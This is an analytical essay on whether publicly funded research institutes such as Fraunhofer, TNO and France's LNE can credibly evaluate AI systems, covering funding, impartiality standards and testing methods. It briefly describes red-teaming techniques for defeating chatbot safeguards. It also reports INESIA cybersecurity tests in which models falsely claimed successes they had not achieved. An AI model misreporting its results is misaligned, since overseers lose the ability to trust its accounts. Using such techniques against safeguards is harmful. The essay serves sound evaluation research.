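# Publicly funded applied research institutes as independent evaluators of AI systems

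## What applied research institutes are and what a credible evaluation needs

An applied research institute has a public mission and some public funding, and does research, testing or measurement for government and industry. Examples include Fraunhofer in Germany, TNO in the Netherlands and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the United States. Their work falls between the basic science done mostly at universities and the development of products by companies. Many have tested other people's technology for decades. Since 2023, governments have also asked several to evaluate artificial intelligence, including frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time).

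Developers of frontier models test their own products and largely choose which results to release. A ministry that wants a second opinion needs an independent evaluation, meaning an assessment by a body that did not make the system and has no stake in the result. Applied research institutes seem well suited to this because they already have laboratories, technical staff and a public mandate. Whether their findings on advanced AI deserve trust depends partly on how governments set them up and who pays them.

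### Kinds of institute

EARTO (2025), the European association of research and technology organisations, represents more than 350 such bodies and defines them as non-profits that combine knowledge, skills and infrastructure to do research and development with public and industrial partners. That definition fits contract research organisations best. Fraunhofer, with 75 institutes and more than 30,000 staff, is the largest of those discussed here; TNO, VTT in Finland and RISE in Sweden do similar work on a smaller scale. They usually start from the technical problem of a client, such as a carmaker or a ministry.

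National measurement institutes began with a narrower purpose. They keep a country's reference standards for quantities such as mass, time and voltage, and work out how to measure new things reliably. NIST does this for the United States, the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE) for France and the National Physical Laboratory for Britain. Metrologists first ask whether two laboratories would get the same number from a test, a habit that is also useful in evaluating AI.

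South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) is a government research institute. The state founded and funds it to develop technology that Korean industry needs, so its programme follows national priorities more closely than the demands of any one client.

These bodies differ from universities, where researchers mostly choose their own questions and answer to their peers. Regulators can demand documents, fine a company or take a product off the market, while a research institute can usually only report what it found. Commercial certifiers such as TÜV SÜD and Bureau Veritas check products and management systems against published standards for a fee. Nonprofit evaluators such as METR, in California, specialise in testing AI and have neither a statutory mission nor a record in older technologies.

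The categories overlap and differ between countries. Germany's national measurement institute is separate from Fraunhofer, while Finland's is part of VTT. RISE is both Sweden's national measurement institute and a contract research organisation. It lists research, consulting, testing and certification among its roles, with internal procedures to prevent conflicts of interest. It also shares responsibility with Linköping University for MIMER, a European "AI factory" built around a supercomputer, which RISE expects to help smaller companies use AI. An institute's name therefore reveals little about whether a given team inside it is a disinterested tester, and one has to look at the team and its funding to find out.

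### How the institutes earn their money

Core funding is public money that an institute receives for its general mission. The rest of its income is tied to particular work, either as project grants from ministries and the European Union or as contract income, which a public or private client pays for a specified job. The 2025 figures below come from the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's *Innovations for People and Markets*, TNO's *Jaarverslag 2025* (its annual report), VTT's *Annual and sustainability report 2025* (2026) and RISE's *Mission and governance*.

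| Institute and total | Core funding | Public project money | Industry income | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraunhofer, contract research, €3,152m | €932m (30%) | €1,254m (40%) | €966m (31%) | – |
| TNO, turnover, €805m | €211m (26%) | €394m (49%) | €99m (12%), Dutch firms only | €101m (13%), clients abroad and international organisations |
| VTT, operating income, €309m | €100m (32%) | €127m (41%) | €71m (23%) | €11m (4%) |
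| RISE | SEK 880m | Government target: at least 30% of revenue outside the core grant | – | – |

The columns are not fully comparable. Fraunhofer's core figure is what remains of its contract research budget after project income, and the total leaves out most defence research and large building projects. Its public project money includes €156 million from foundations, universities and other smaller sources. The Dutch state contributed €396 million to TNO, but ministries earmarked €184 million of it for themes and tasks they chose, such as defence research and the national geological survey. Counting the whole contribution as core funding would raise TNO's core share from 26 to 49 percent. RISE reports its state grant but no matching breakdown of its other income, though RISE's *Financial reports* put net turnover at SEK 1,138 million for the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, the grant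 equals roughly a fifth of annual turnover.

In total, public money pays for about 70 to 75 percent of the work at Fraunhofer, TNO and VTT. This protects them from dependence on any single company, but less than the totals suggest. The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft's *Finances* describes a "resulting pressure to acquire contracts" and counts it as a strength, because it keeps research close to the market. The pressure falls on individual institutes, which operate as separate profit centres. Fraunhofer's contracts with industry, excluding licence fees, came to €768 million in 2025, or about €10 million per institute. A client paying €2 million a year would therefore supply a fifth of an average institute's income from industry contracts, but very little of the whole organisation's income.

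Core funding does not always insulate an institute from industry either. RISE says it divides its state grant among its units according to how much other turnover each one earns. A research council, whose members include people from Ericsson, Saab, Volvo and AstraZeneca, advises RISE's board on how to distribute the money. The Swedish government also sets RISE a target of at least 75 percent positive answers in its customer survey. These arrangements suit an organisation that exists to help companies innovate, but they suit an evaluator less well, because an evaluator must sometimes tell a company that its product is unsafe.

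The state also has interests that could bias an evaluation. Fraunhofer, RISE and VTT all have a mission to strengthen national industry, and TNO wants to help create at least two Dutch technology companies worth over a billion. An institute with such a mission might judge a domestic AI developer too leniently or a foreign one too harshly. Core funding removes the dependence on clients but not this risk of bias.

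### What evaluating an AI model involves

"Evaluation" covers several kinds of work, mostly capability tests, tests of safeguards, and audits of a developer's procedures. *Under the radar?* (2024), a study by the London-based Ada Lovelace Institute, drew on a literature review and interviews with 16 experts and found no agreed terminology or set of methods.

A capability test measures what a model can do. The evaluator picks tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, and fixes the wording of the instructions, the tools the model may use, and the number of attempts. A person or a program then grades the answers, often against a benchmark, a standard set of questions used to compare models. A good score shows that the model has the ability, but a poor score is harder to interpret because better instructions or tools might have raised it.

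In a test of safeguards, the evaluator tries to get past the protections that a developer has put around a model, such as training to refuse certain requests or a filter that blocks dangerous answers. Specialists call this red teaming. The useful result is usually a record of how many hours and how much skill the attacks took and how often they worked, because a failure to get through may only mean that nobody tried hard enough.

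An audit of procedures examines whether a developer followed its own safety policy. The auditor reads the policy, then checks records and interviews staff to find out, for example, whether the required tests took place before release and whether anyone acted on the results. The auditor needs access to documents and people because prompting the model can't answer these questions.

For bicycle helmets, by comparison, the European standard requires the laboratory to drop the helmet onto a flat anvil at 5.42 metres per second and to fail it if the dummy head experiences more than 250 times the acceleration of gravity. Someone else has already decided which danger matters, how to simulate it and how much is too much. The laboratory makes a careful measurement that another laboratory can repeat.

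The EU AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many systems. Such a model has no equivalent of that anvil. The same model may draft letters in one product and control software in another, so the evaluator must first set the scope of the evaluation by deciding which uses and harms to examine. The Ada Lovelace Institute contrasts AI with aerospace and medicine, where strong theory helps to show that a safety test generalises beyond the laboratory. General-purpose AI models lack such theory.

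AI systems are also hard to test in practice. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the answer. A developer may have trained the model on the benchmark, deliberately or not, which the Ada Lovelace Institute likens to seeing the exam paper beforehand. Results for one configuration may also be a poor guide to another, because a customer who trains the model further on their own data can undo its safety training, and the version the public uses often has filters that the underlying model lacks.

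A model can pass every test and still give many harmful answers in use. Suppose an evaluator makes *n* independent attempts to get a harmful answer and all of them fail. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of that outcome is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence. After 1,000 failed attempts, the true rate could be as high as 0.3 percent, or 3,000 harmful answers per million such requests. This bound also assumes that the test attempts resemble real ones, which they may not, because an attacker who finds a trick that works will use it every time.

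### Four conditions for a credible evaluation

Readers can seldom repeat a test themselves, so they have to judge the circumstances in which it was done. Most of what can go wrong is a failure of one of four conditions: independence, access, competence and freedom to publish. To see how each can fail on its own, suppose a state institute agrees to test whether a chatbot's safeguards stop it from helping a user make a nerve agent.

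Independence means that the evaluator did not make the system and has nothing to gain or lose from the result. Suppose the institute has able chemists, full access and the right to publish, but also owns a tenth of a start-up whose only product runs on this chatbot. A bad result would cut the value of its shares. The team may well be honest, but a test like this involves dozens of judgement calls about which half-useful answers count as help, and an outsider cannot tell whether the shares influenced those calls.

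Access is the ability to examine the relevant system in enough depth, and early enough, for the answer to be useful. An institute with no stake in the result may still get only the public chat window. This is black-box access, which lets it see inputs and outputs but not the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), internal states or training records. Suppose the chat window has a chemistry filter and the chatbot refuses every request the institute tries, while business customers use the same model without the filter. The institute's finding would be correct for the public chatbot but would not show what the model does for those customers. Late access can also make an evaluation less useful. Without pre-release access, which is permission to test a model before its developer releases it, the evaluator can only describe a risk to which the public is already exposed.

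An evaluator can have both and still lack competence. The institute's laboratory, which is excellent at testing electronics, gives the unfiltered model 500 harmful requests from a well-known public list and records 500 refusals. But the developer had trained the model on that list. An experienced red team would have written new requests, split a dangerous question into innocent-looking parts, or tried another language. A competent evaluator must understand the hazard, in this case chemistry, as well as the model, and few organisations are strong in both.

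Finally, freedom to publish is the evaluator's right to release its findings without the consent of the developer or client. Suppose an institute does everything well and gets past a model's safeguards in two days, but its contract lets the developer approve any publication. The developer approves one page, saying that an independent institute tested the model and that improvements followed. The public is reassured and does not learn how quickly the safeguards failed. Some limits on publication don't give the developer a veto. An evaluator can reasonably withhold instructions for an attack, or wait a fixed number of weeks while the developer repairs the fault, provided that the evaluator decides what happens after that.

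An evaluation may not need to meet all four conditions if others can check it. Scientists with obvious interests often publish credible work because others can check their results, and an evaluator who released every prompt and answer would need less of the public's trust in its independence. This argument is reasonable for models that anyone can download, but much weaker for a frontier model that only its developer controls, because a second team would need the same permission as the first and some of the results are too dangerous to publish.

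The conditions can also conflict. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute found that evaluation was voluntary in practice, and that evaluators without an existing relationship with a company had limited access. When evaluation is voluntary, a developer can offer deeper access in exchange for confidentiality, or grant it to evaluators it expects to be friendly. Competence can also conflict with independence, since many of the people who know frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them. An institute may therefore weaken one condition by strengthening another, and meeting three of them well does not make up for failing the fourth.

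### The impartiality rules that already bind laboratories

Testing laboratories worked on some of these problems long before AI. The main international standard for them is ISO/IEC 17025, whose current edition dates from 2017. A laboratory must meet it to gain accreditation, which is a formal finding by a national accreditation body that the laboratory is competent to do specified tests. Many clients and some laws require accreditation.

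Under the standard, the laboratory is responsible for its own impartiality and must not let commercial, financial or other pressures compromise its work. It must keep looking for risks to impartiality, including those that arise from ownership, shared management, finances and contracts. When it finds one, it must be able to show how it removes or reduces the risk. Other clauses cover competence. Staff must have the right skills, and a laboratory that invents a method must validate it by showing that it suits its purpose.

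ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection, which relies more on professional judgement than a laboratory test does. An audit of a developer's procedures, or an open-ended attempt to break safeguards, is arguably closer to inspection than to the helmet test. The 2012 edition sorts inspection bodies by their independence. A type A body may not belong to a legal entity that designs, makes, supplies, owns or uses the items it inspects. A type B body is an in-house unit that inspects only for its parent organisation. A type C body may belong to an organisation that designs or makes such items, as long as it keeps its inspectors separate from the people who do the other work. An institute that trains its own language models would struggle to claim type A status for inspecting language models.

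Both standards allow a product's maker to choose and pay the body that examines it. They require the laboratory to manage the risk that this payment creates, which is less strict than requiring it to have no stake in the result. A laboratory can also meet ISO/IEC 17025 while colleagues in the same institute do research for the same client, if it can show how it keeps that relationship from affecting the test.

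The laboratory and its client largely decide what a test covers. If a developer orders a test of its chatbot in English, the laboratory must do that test properly, but the standard does not require it to test in Korean as well. Neither standard gives the laboratory a right to see anything the developer prefers to withhold. Accreditation covers only the activities on the laboratory's official list, so accreditation for testing radio equipment is not evidence that an institute can test AI models.

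The rules can even keep results from the public. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to treat what it learns or creates during the work as confidential, unless the client has made it public, the two have agreed otherwise, or the law requires disclosure. This is reasonable protection for a manufacturer worried about trade secrets, but it also makes the results of a frontier model evaluation confidential by default. An institute that wants to publish them has to secure the right in its contract before testing starts.

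## France's national testing laboratory (LNE) and its AI evaluation work

LNE, France's national measurement institute, has evaluated AI systems since 2008. It opened in 1901 to provide measurement and testing for French industry. Since 1978 its legal status has allowed it, as a public body, to sell services much as a company does, under the supervision of the industry ministry. LNE calibrates instruments, tests and certifies products, and coordinates the ten laboratories that maintain France's measurement standards. It had 589 employees at the end of 2024, or about 1,000 including its subsidiaries.

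The best account of how LNE works is *Inspection du Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE)* (2025), a government inspection report by de Mercey and Pillet for the economy ministry. It draws on interviews with LNE's managers, staff, board members and outside partners. De Mercey and Pillet showed LNE's director general a draft and adjusted some wording at the request of LNE and the ministry. They admire LNE's financial results, so their criticisms don't come from hostility.

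### Income and dependence in 2024

Excluding its subsidiaries, LNE had operating income of €73.5 million in 2024. Commercial sales brought in €47.0 million and the state's operating subsidy €11.9 million. De Mercey and Pillet put LNE's "own resources" at nearly 80 percent of its receipts, which is unusual for a French public body of this type. These figures measure different kinds of dependence, so quoting only one can make LNE look like either a state laboratory or a private one.

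| LNE in 2024 | Amount | Share of operating income |
|---|---|---|
| State operating subsidy | €11.9m | 16% |
| Commercial sales | €47.0m | 64% |
| All sales | €54.8m | 75% |
| Largest single contract | about €2m | 3% |

The subsidy's 16 percent share indicates how much a cut in general state support would hurt LNE. That share is roughly half the core funding share of Fraunhofer, TNO or VTT. But it understates the state's role, because the government also gave LNE €5.3 million for national measurement standards and €3.4 million towards investment. Research contracts, many of them under public programmes, added €6.8 million.

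Commercial sales measure how much LNE relies on selling its services, but they are a poor measure of how much it relies on private companies, because public authorities also buy tests. LNE's largest contract is with the interior ministry, which pays it about €2 million a year to check breathalysers. Commercial sales alone do not reach the 80 percent figure, so "own resources" must include other earned income, presumably from research contracts. LNE can therefore earn most of its income and still get a good part of it from the state.

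LNE's commercial income also helps fund its public-service work, which includes national standards, research and technical advice to government. This work cost €30.1 million in 2024. Grants and research contracts covered €28.8 million, and LNE took the rest from its commercial margin. The state's grant for French metrology had lost nearly 20 percent of its real value in ten years. In 2025 the public-service subsidy fell by another 7.2 percent, according to LNE's *Rapport d'activité 2025*, and the commercial side contributed €2.9 million, or about 6 percent of its sales. LNE presents this contribution as a way its legal form benefits the state. It also means that core funding gives LNE little independence from its clients, whose fees help pay for the public mission.

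### Commercial pressure and safeguards

For about ten years LNE has managed its activities by margin (income minus costs) and no longer by sales. Each activity has a target, and those that compete with private laboratories must never run at a loss. Operational directors, department heads and sales staff receive bonuses that depend on the margins they achieve. Bonuses for managers and sales staff can reach 15 percent of pay. All employees are in a profit-sharing scheme, which paid its maximum of 6 percent of the wage bill in 2024 and 2025, up from 3.3 percent in 2023.

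None of this rewards anyone for passing a bad product, since a test costs the same whatever its result. But a manager with a margin target still has reason to keep regular clients happy and to avoid slow, open-ended work that a fixed fee doesn't cover. The second incentive may matter more for AI, where red teaming can take many hours. De Mercey and Pillet report no case of a client buying a favourable result, but they were inspecting LNE's management and did not recheck its tests.

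The effect is easier to see in what LNE chooses to test. Its previous contract with the state included support for market surveillance, in which public authorities check products already on sale. The 2025–2029 contract drops that objective because LNE had stopped the tests. Those on protective masks were no longer needed, while those on toys and childcare articles were losing money and the authorities ordered very few of them. LNE also left the standards committee on toy safety, though its Hong Kong joint venture still tests toys for manufacturers, importers and distributors. France's national laboratory therefore gave up one way of finding dangerous toys, partly because it lost money. The decision is defensible given LNE's shrinking subsidy, and the authorities share the blame for ordering so few tests. A test for a rare but severe misuse of AI could also be dropped, since it would cost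 a lot and have few buyers.

LNE has an ethics committee for such conflicts, with an outside chair, but it advises the director general. A 2019 inspection recommended placing it under the board of directors. Six years later, de Mercey and Pillet found that the committee still did not really report to the board, some of whose members wanted more transparency, and repeated the recommendation. LNE's new contract with the state extends the committee's remit to impartiality but doesn't change whom it answers to, so an employee who thought management had interfered with a test would be complaining to a committee that advises management.

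The board has 21 members: seven from the state, seven elected or appointed from the staff, and seven outsiders, including two consumer representatives. Its chair, Grégoire Olivier, is an executive at the carmaker Stellantis. The inspectors thought business had too few seats and recommended adding someone from industry. That makes sense for an institute that sells to industry, though each such seat creates a possible conflict of interest when the institute evaluates industry's products.

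However, LNE has about 5,000 clients, who spend an average of roughly €9,400 a year on its commercial services, so no company could do it much harm by leaving. LNE also keeps separate accounts for its public-service and commercial work, which lets the state check that its subsidy pays only for the former. This protects taxpayers and competing laboratories from unfair subsidies, but it does much less to keep tests impartial, because LNE may still want the client's next order. Outside supervision helps somewhat more. A government commissioner and a state financial controller attend board meetings, and LNE holds 39 accreditations from Cofrac, the French accreditation body.

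### How LNE tests AI

LNE (2025) says it has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems in language processing, image processing and robotics. The systems its clients have submitted include video surveillance systems, voice assistants, air traffic management software and medical devices.

In LNE's basic method for evaluating language systems, people prepare the correct answers, such as an accurate transcript of a recording, and LNE's software compares the system's output with them. The usual score for transcription is the word error rate, (*S* + *D* + *I*)/*N*, where *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of words the system replaced, left out and added, and *N* is the number of words in the correct transcript. Two laboratories that use the same recordings and count errors in the same way should get nearly the same result.

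LNE is now applying this approach to defence. Its *Rapport recherche 2025* describes ARCHER, a five-year project with funding from the European Defence Fund, in which three consortia compete to transcribe speech, read text in images, translate, and identify topics or situations. The material may include rare languages and noisy recordings. LNE helps set the measures and analyse the results. It held a trial round in 2025 to check the procedure before any scores counted.

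Robots need a different method because their mistakes depend on their surroundings. LNE's AI evaluation laboratory, LE.IA, tests them on a series of increasingly realistic platforms.

1. On LE.IA Simulation, in use since 2023, engineers test only the algorithm, inside a computer model. They can vary the surroundings several million times and repeat any test exactly. They do not learn how quickly the real robot processes data or how well its motors respond.
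2. LE.IA Immersion, which opened near Paris in May 2024, puts the real robot in front of a 300-degree screen. Cameras track its movements, and the simulator makes a digital copy of the robot move in the same way. The test now includes the robot's reaction time, battery life and on-board computing power. The platform cost about €1.5 million, of which an EU programme contributed half.
3. LE.IA Action is for physical trials on rough ground, in mazes, and with handles and valves, some of them similar to NIST's. A climatic chamber varies the temperature. De Mercey and Pillet expected it to open in the coming years, and LNE already lists it among its services.

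In a recent simulation project, LNE's researchers used videos of a real situation to build a digital copy in which they could change the lighting and a human worker's appearance, gestures and movements. They then examined whether a robot remained productive and safe beside the worker. Staging all those variations with a real person would take far longer, and some would be dangerous.

LNE's work for Median Technologies, a French company, is closer to what AI regulation will require. Median's software finds nodules in lung scans and estimates whether they are malignant. LNE first read the technical documents that the EU AI Act requires, met the development teams, and wrote a report on how mature their processes were. It then drew up a plan that fixed the task, data, measures and procedure, tested the software's two most critical functions, and compared its results with Median's. Fixing the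 plan beforehand is good practice because it prevents either side from changing the measures after seeing the results.

The same case also raises questions about independence and publication. In an interview for LNE's annual report, Median's vice-president for regulatory affairs praised LNE's experts for suggesting approaches that the company had not considered. This helps the client, but an evaluator that has advised on a product is partly judging its own advice. LNE also owns GMED, which certifies medical devices under EU law and paid LNE €2 million in royalties in 2025. A manufacturer could in principle buy preparatory help from LNE and a certificate from GMED. The annual report includes Median's favourable account of the evaluation but none of LNE's own test results.

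### Why companies have bought few AI tests

LNE earned €1.153 million from 19 AI research contracts in 2024, about 2 percent of its total sales and €120,000 more than in 2023. It had also hoped to sell tests to companies, and de Mercey and Pillet describe it as at a crossroads because those sales have not come. Several public contracts ended in 2024, and LNE could not replace them. It acknowledges that most of the demand for its AI work comes from public authorities.

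The inspectors attributed much of the problem to the AI Act, whose requirements remained uncertain for companies, especially small ones. A firm that doesn't yet know which test the law will require has good reason to wait, even when an EU programme pays part of LNE's fee. Companies tend to buy independent tests when they have to, and the AI Act had not yet made them do so. LNE's other businesses support this explanation. A French law of February 2025 stopped software publishers from certifying their own cash-register systems and made independent certification compulsory, and LNE's certification work in that field grew markedly. In medical devices, the EU extended its transition periods, and some manufacturers postponed certification for several years.

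LNE's AI department has weak sales and lives largely on public money, so it has little to lose by displeasing an AI developer. That would change if its commercial plans succeeded. A developer that spent €500,000 a year would account for about 1 percent of LNE's commercial sales, but that sum equals more than 40 percent of what the AI research contracts brought in. LNE has enough other clients to withstand losing that developer, but the evaluators would know that the developer's money paid for their jobs.

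### INESIA, an institute without a legal existence of its own

The French government launched the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA) on 31 January 2025, days before hosting an international AI summit. INESIA is France's member of the international network of government AI safety institutes. Its tasks are to analyse AI risks to national security, support regulators, and evaluate how well and how reliably models work.

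INESIA is an arrangement among four existing bodies, not a new legal entity. They are LNE; ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency; Inria, the national research institute for computer science; and PEReN, a government centre of technical expertise on digital regulation. The general secretariat for defence and national security and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate steer them. De Mercey and Pillet expected INESIA's money to come from existing programmes, notably €36 million set aside for a "grand challenge" on AI evaluation, all of it unspent. In early 2025 LNE was still waiting for a roadmap.

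This design let France use experienced teams without years of recruitment. But INESIA has no legal personality, so it cannot sign a confidentiality agreement with a developer, hire staff or go to court over access. One of its members has to do these things instead, and each member has its own rules on secrecy and publication. The enterprise directorate, which supervises LNE and helps to steer INESIA, also promotes French business, so INESIA, like Fraunhofer and VTT, risks being lenient towards domestic developers.

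In its early contributions, LNE helped build a public ranking of language models by their command of French language and culture, and took part in the international network's study of how evaluations differ across ten languages. ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* reviews a scientific day that INESIA later held on what AI means for the security of critical information systems.

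According to Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026), the institute published its first work on 7 December 2026, nearly two years after its launch, including a report on what AI models can do in cybersecurity. *L'ANSSI a confié un tunnel routier et le noyau Linux* (Boero, 2026) describes tests that included flaws in the Linux kernel and a replica of a road tunnel, where models took control of the fans. The models performed impressively on some tasks and struggled with others. They also claimed successes they had not achieved, so an evaluator who relied on their accounts of an attack would have overestimated their abilities.

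The other product was PANAME, a free software library for checking whether a model has memorised personal data. Anyone can inspect the code and rerun the tests.

Both projects come much closer to frontier model evaluation than LNE's language rankings do. But Boero credits the cybersecurity report to ANSSI, Inria and PEReN, and Lausson (2026), in *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*, credits the library to the same three bodies and CNIL, the French data protection authority. Neither credits LNE. Inria also leads a new €13.5 million research programme on the safety and reliability of AI systems, which LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026) announced in October. Much of the growth in France's ability to test advanced models is happening outside LNE.

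### Pay and recruitment

The state limits how fast LNE may raise the average pay of its existing staff, even though LNE earns most of its income itself. LNE complains that its limit is low compared with those of other public bodies and that it receives the figure months after its board has approved the budget. It has asked several times for an exemption. An agreement in principle seemed close in 2024 but was not reached, and de Mercey and Pillet urged the budget ministry to reopen the discussion. They consider recruiting and retaining skilled people LNE's main management problem, and LNE ranks the loss of skills among its three most serious risks.

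LNE's own pay scale made matters worse. Managers and staff told the inspectors that its bonuses rewarded seniority more than good work. Employees narrowly rejected a reform in 2022. Management and unions agreed on a new system in November 2025, and since January 2026 pay has depended more on individual performance. The new system cannot solve the separate problem of the state's limit on overall pay increases.

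LNE's recruitment figures do not point to a crisis, but they include chemists, technicians and sales staff, whose skills AI developers seldom want. An experienced AI evaluator can leave for a developer or a specialist nonprofit that no French ministry controls. LNE hired 49 permanent employees in 2024, about 8.5 percent of its permanent workforce, and the inspectors note that staff turnover is higher in industry. In 2025 it hired 93 people and ended the year with 613. It expects its workforce to grow by only 5 percent by the end of 2030, which is about 30 people for all its expanding activities, including AI evaluation.

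### From speech and robots to frontier models

In most of LNE's AI work, someone could establish the right answer, such as the correct transcript of a recording or whether a lung nodule is malignant. Tests of frontier models often lack this advantage. For example, there is no answer key for whether a model would help an untrained person build a weapon.

LNE's record also contains little evidence of skill at red teaming. Its robot tests vary the light, the terrain or the behaviour of a worker, whereas red teaming a chatbot requires a person to study its safeguards and look for ways to defeat them. LNE also moved some of its expertise in attack and defence out of the laboratory in 2025, when it transferred its cybersecurity certification staff to BYCYB, a company that sells intrusion tests and code audits and that LNE owns in equal shares with a private partner.

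LNE's experience in language carries over better. Safety training that works in English may work less well in another language, and LNE knows how to assemble reliable test material in several. Its simulators may also be useful. Like a robot, an AI agent that operates a computer can make an early mistake that worsens everything after it, so the evaluator must observe the whole sequence of actions. The replica tunnel in the cybersecurity report used a similar idea. LNE would still need people who know software and its weaknesses as well as LNE's roboticists know robots.

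Above all, metrologists could add a check on the evaluators themselves. In 2025, LNE, 15 other members of a French nanomaterials association and the European Commission's laboratory each analysed the same five samples and sets of images with their own software, then compared the results. Evaluators of frontier models could do the same with one model and one set of tasks. If their scores differed widely, nobody should rely on any single laboratory's score, however well known the laboratory. The ten-language study was a step in this direction.

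All of this work depends on the developer's cooperation. Median gave LNE its documents and access to its teams because it wanted to prepare for the AI Act and a future certification. LNE's report for 2025 describes no test of an unreleased frontier model. The companies that make the most capable models are mostly American or Chinese and do not need LNE's approval to sell in most of the world, so they have much less reason than Median to give LNE access.

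## Fraunhofer and TNO as both builders and testers of AI

LNE evaluates AI systems that other organisations make. Fraunhofer and TNO do this too, but they also help build language models, some of which compete with models that a ministry might ask them to test. Both have long examined other people's technology, including diesel cars and Germany's electronic patient record. Their AI evaluation work is newer, and most of it helps organisations use AI responsibly.

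### Fraunhofer's assessment catalogue

Fraunhofer's best-known method for evaluating AI comes from its Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (IAIS). *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) sets out a catalogue for assessing machine-learning applications, first published in German in 2021. Its six dimensions are reliability, fairness, transparency, data protection, safety and security, and how much control people keep over the system.

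The assessor first rates how much damage a failure could do in each dimension and skips any dimension rated "low". For the others, the assessor identifies the specific risks, states an objective for each, and turns the objective into criteria, with numbers where possible. The developer then lists the measures it has taken in the data, the model, the surrounding software and day-to-day operation. Each measure needs evidence, which may be an explanatory document, a test report or a process description. Finally, the assessor compares the evidence with the criteria and judges the remaining risk.

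The catalogue lists automated lending as an example of a "high" need for protection in fairness. Suppose a bank's software decides who gets a loan, and the assessor wants to know whether it treats women worse than men. The bank runs the software on the records of 2,000 past borrowers that were not used to train it. The numbers are invented.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers in the test | 1,000 | 1,000 |
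| Repaid their loan | 800 | 900 |
| Software would approve | 750 (75%) | 750 (75%) |
| Repaid, but software would refuse | 80 (10% of those who repaid) | 162 (18% of those who repaid) |

The catalogue lists more than a dozen definitions of fairness, and the result depends on which one the bank uses. The software approves men and women at equal rates, which satisfies one definition. Another requires that reliable borrowers of either sex run the same risk of refusal, and on that measure the software shows a gap of eight percentage points. The bank has to choose a definition, justify it, and set a target, such as a gap of at most two points.

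Under the second definition, the bank would need to narrow the gap. It could give some training records more weight or adjust the software's decisions afterwards. It would then retest the model on unseen data, test the whole application in case a later rule brings the gap back, and set up regular checks once the software is in use. If the gap fell only to three points, the software would not automatically fail. The assessor would record the shortfall, decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable, and consider whether closing the gap further would make the software less accurate.

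This procedure makes disagreements easy to locate, since a critic can point to the definition, the target or the test. But the catalogue sets no thresholds, because a limit that suits one application would be too strict or too lax for another. The developer can therefore propose the target and also supply the test results. Poretschkin and colleagues note that assurance is higher when an assessor runs separate tests. Two assessments can both follow the catalogue but differ greatly in how much anyone outside the company checked.

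The method also requires a clearly defined application. An assessor could use it on a bank's lending software even if that software ran on a frontier model. It is much less useful for assessing the frontier model itself, which has no single purpose from which to derive the risks and targets.

### TNO's evaluation toolkit

TNO's work starts from the problems of organisations that have bought or want to buy generative AI. TNO's *How do you measure something that keeps changing?* (2026) describes a toolkit that the institute was developing with such organisations in February 2026. It gives the example of a municipal chatbot that doesn't know when the town hall opens and invents an answer.

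TNO's researchers identified six obstacles to testing a system like this. Nobody can fully explain how the model reaches its answers. The same question can produce different answers, and several differently worded answers can all be right. Human graders disagree with one another. Many benchmarks are of poor quality, too easy for current models or focused on the United States. There are also so many benchmarks that model producers can pick the ones on which their models score well, which leaves buyers unsure what a score means.

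The toolkit is meant to cover five properties: whether the system does its job, whether its answers are biased, how much energy and water it uses, how open its makers are about its training and workings, and whether its wider social and organisational effects justify its cost. TNO proposes to combine benchmarks, human grading and grading by other language models, depending on the setting. It has built a Dutch benchmark for bias and improved it through crowdsourcing. It also wants a municipality to be able to rerun the whole test whenever the supplier changes the model.

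All this is sensible, and AI testing often lacks repeatability. But the toolkit mainly helps organisations decide whether a system suits their purposes. A municipality, for example, has little reason to check whether the model behind its chatbot could help someone attack a power grid.

Fraunhofer and TNO may have good methods, but neither appears to have published a safety evaluation of a current frontier model, the kind of system that worries governments most. Neither appears to have announced pre-release access to such a model. Their staff can use commercial models as any customer can, but that is black-box access.

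### The language models they build

The Dutch government is paying €13.5 million for GPT-NL, a language model that TNO is building with the Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI) and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutions. The model has 26 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, according to TNO's *GPT-NL* (2026) slides. The builders trained it from scratch on data they had permission to use, including the archives of Dutch news publishers. About 25 people work on it.

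Pilots of GPT-NL began in February 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026), a TNO team installs the model on the customer's own computers and tests it over three to six months. The customer pays for staff hours and a licence, plus an optional community fee.

The first customers were close to the project. The interior ministry financed three of the five pilots, and the other two were at TNO and NFI themselves. TNO's progress report *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026) describes the three ministry pilots. One tests GPT-NL in Gem, a chatbot that nearly 30 municipalities use. Another compares it with the best model now used in HIP, a tool that helps civil servants write clearer letters. In the third, TNO compares GPT-NL's answers about government services with those of the commercial model the ministry now uses.

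Some later partners also have an interest in the model's success. CENL's *KB Becomes Launching Partner of GPT-NL* (2026) reports that the Dutch national library joined in June. The library had already supplied training text and sits on the project's content board. TNO's *GPT-NL* project page lists a newsroom test with the publisher DPG Media in November. DPG belongs to the publishers' association that provided the news archives, as Silicon Canals' *Dutch news publishers, TNO to build GPT-NL* notes. Professional users will pay a licence fee, and IO+'s *GPT-NL opens up* reports that part of it will go to data providers.

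Fraunhofer has helped to build at least two models. Two of its institutes, IAIS and IIS, led the consortium behind Teuken-7B, which covers all 24 official EU languages, according to Converge Digest's *Germany Drives AI Sovereignty with OpenGPT-X and Teuken-7B LLM*. Both institutes are partners in Soofi S, a larger model for German industry. TU Darmstadt's *AI for Europe* puts federal funding for the project at €20 million, shared among universities, research institutes and companies. The consortium trained Soofi S on Deutsche Telekom's computers.

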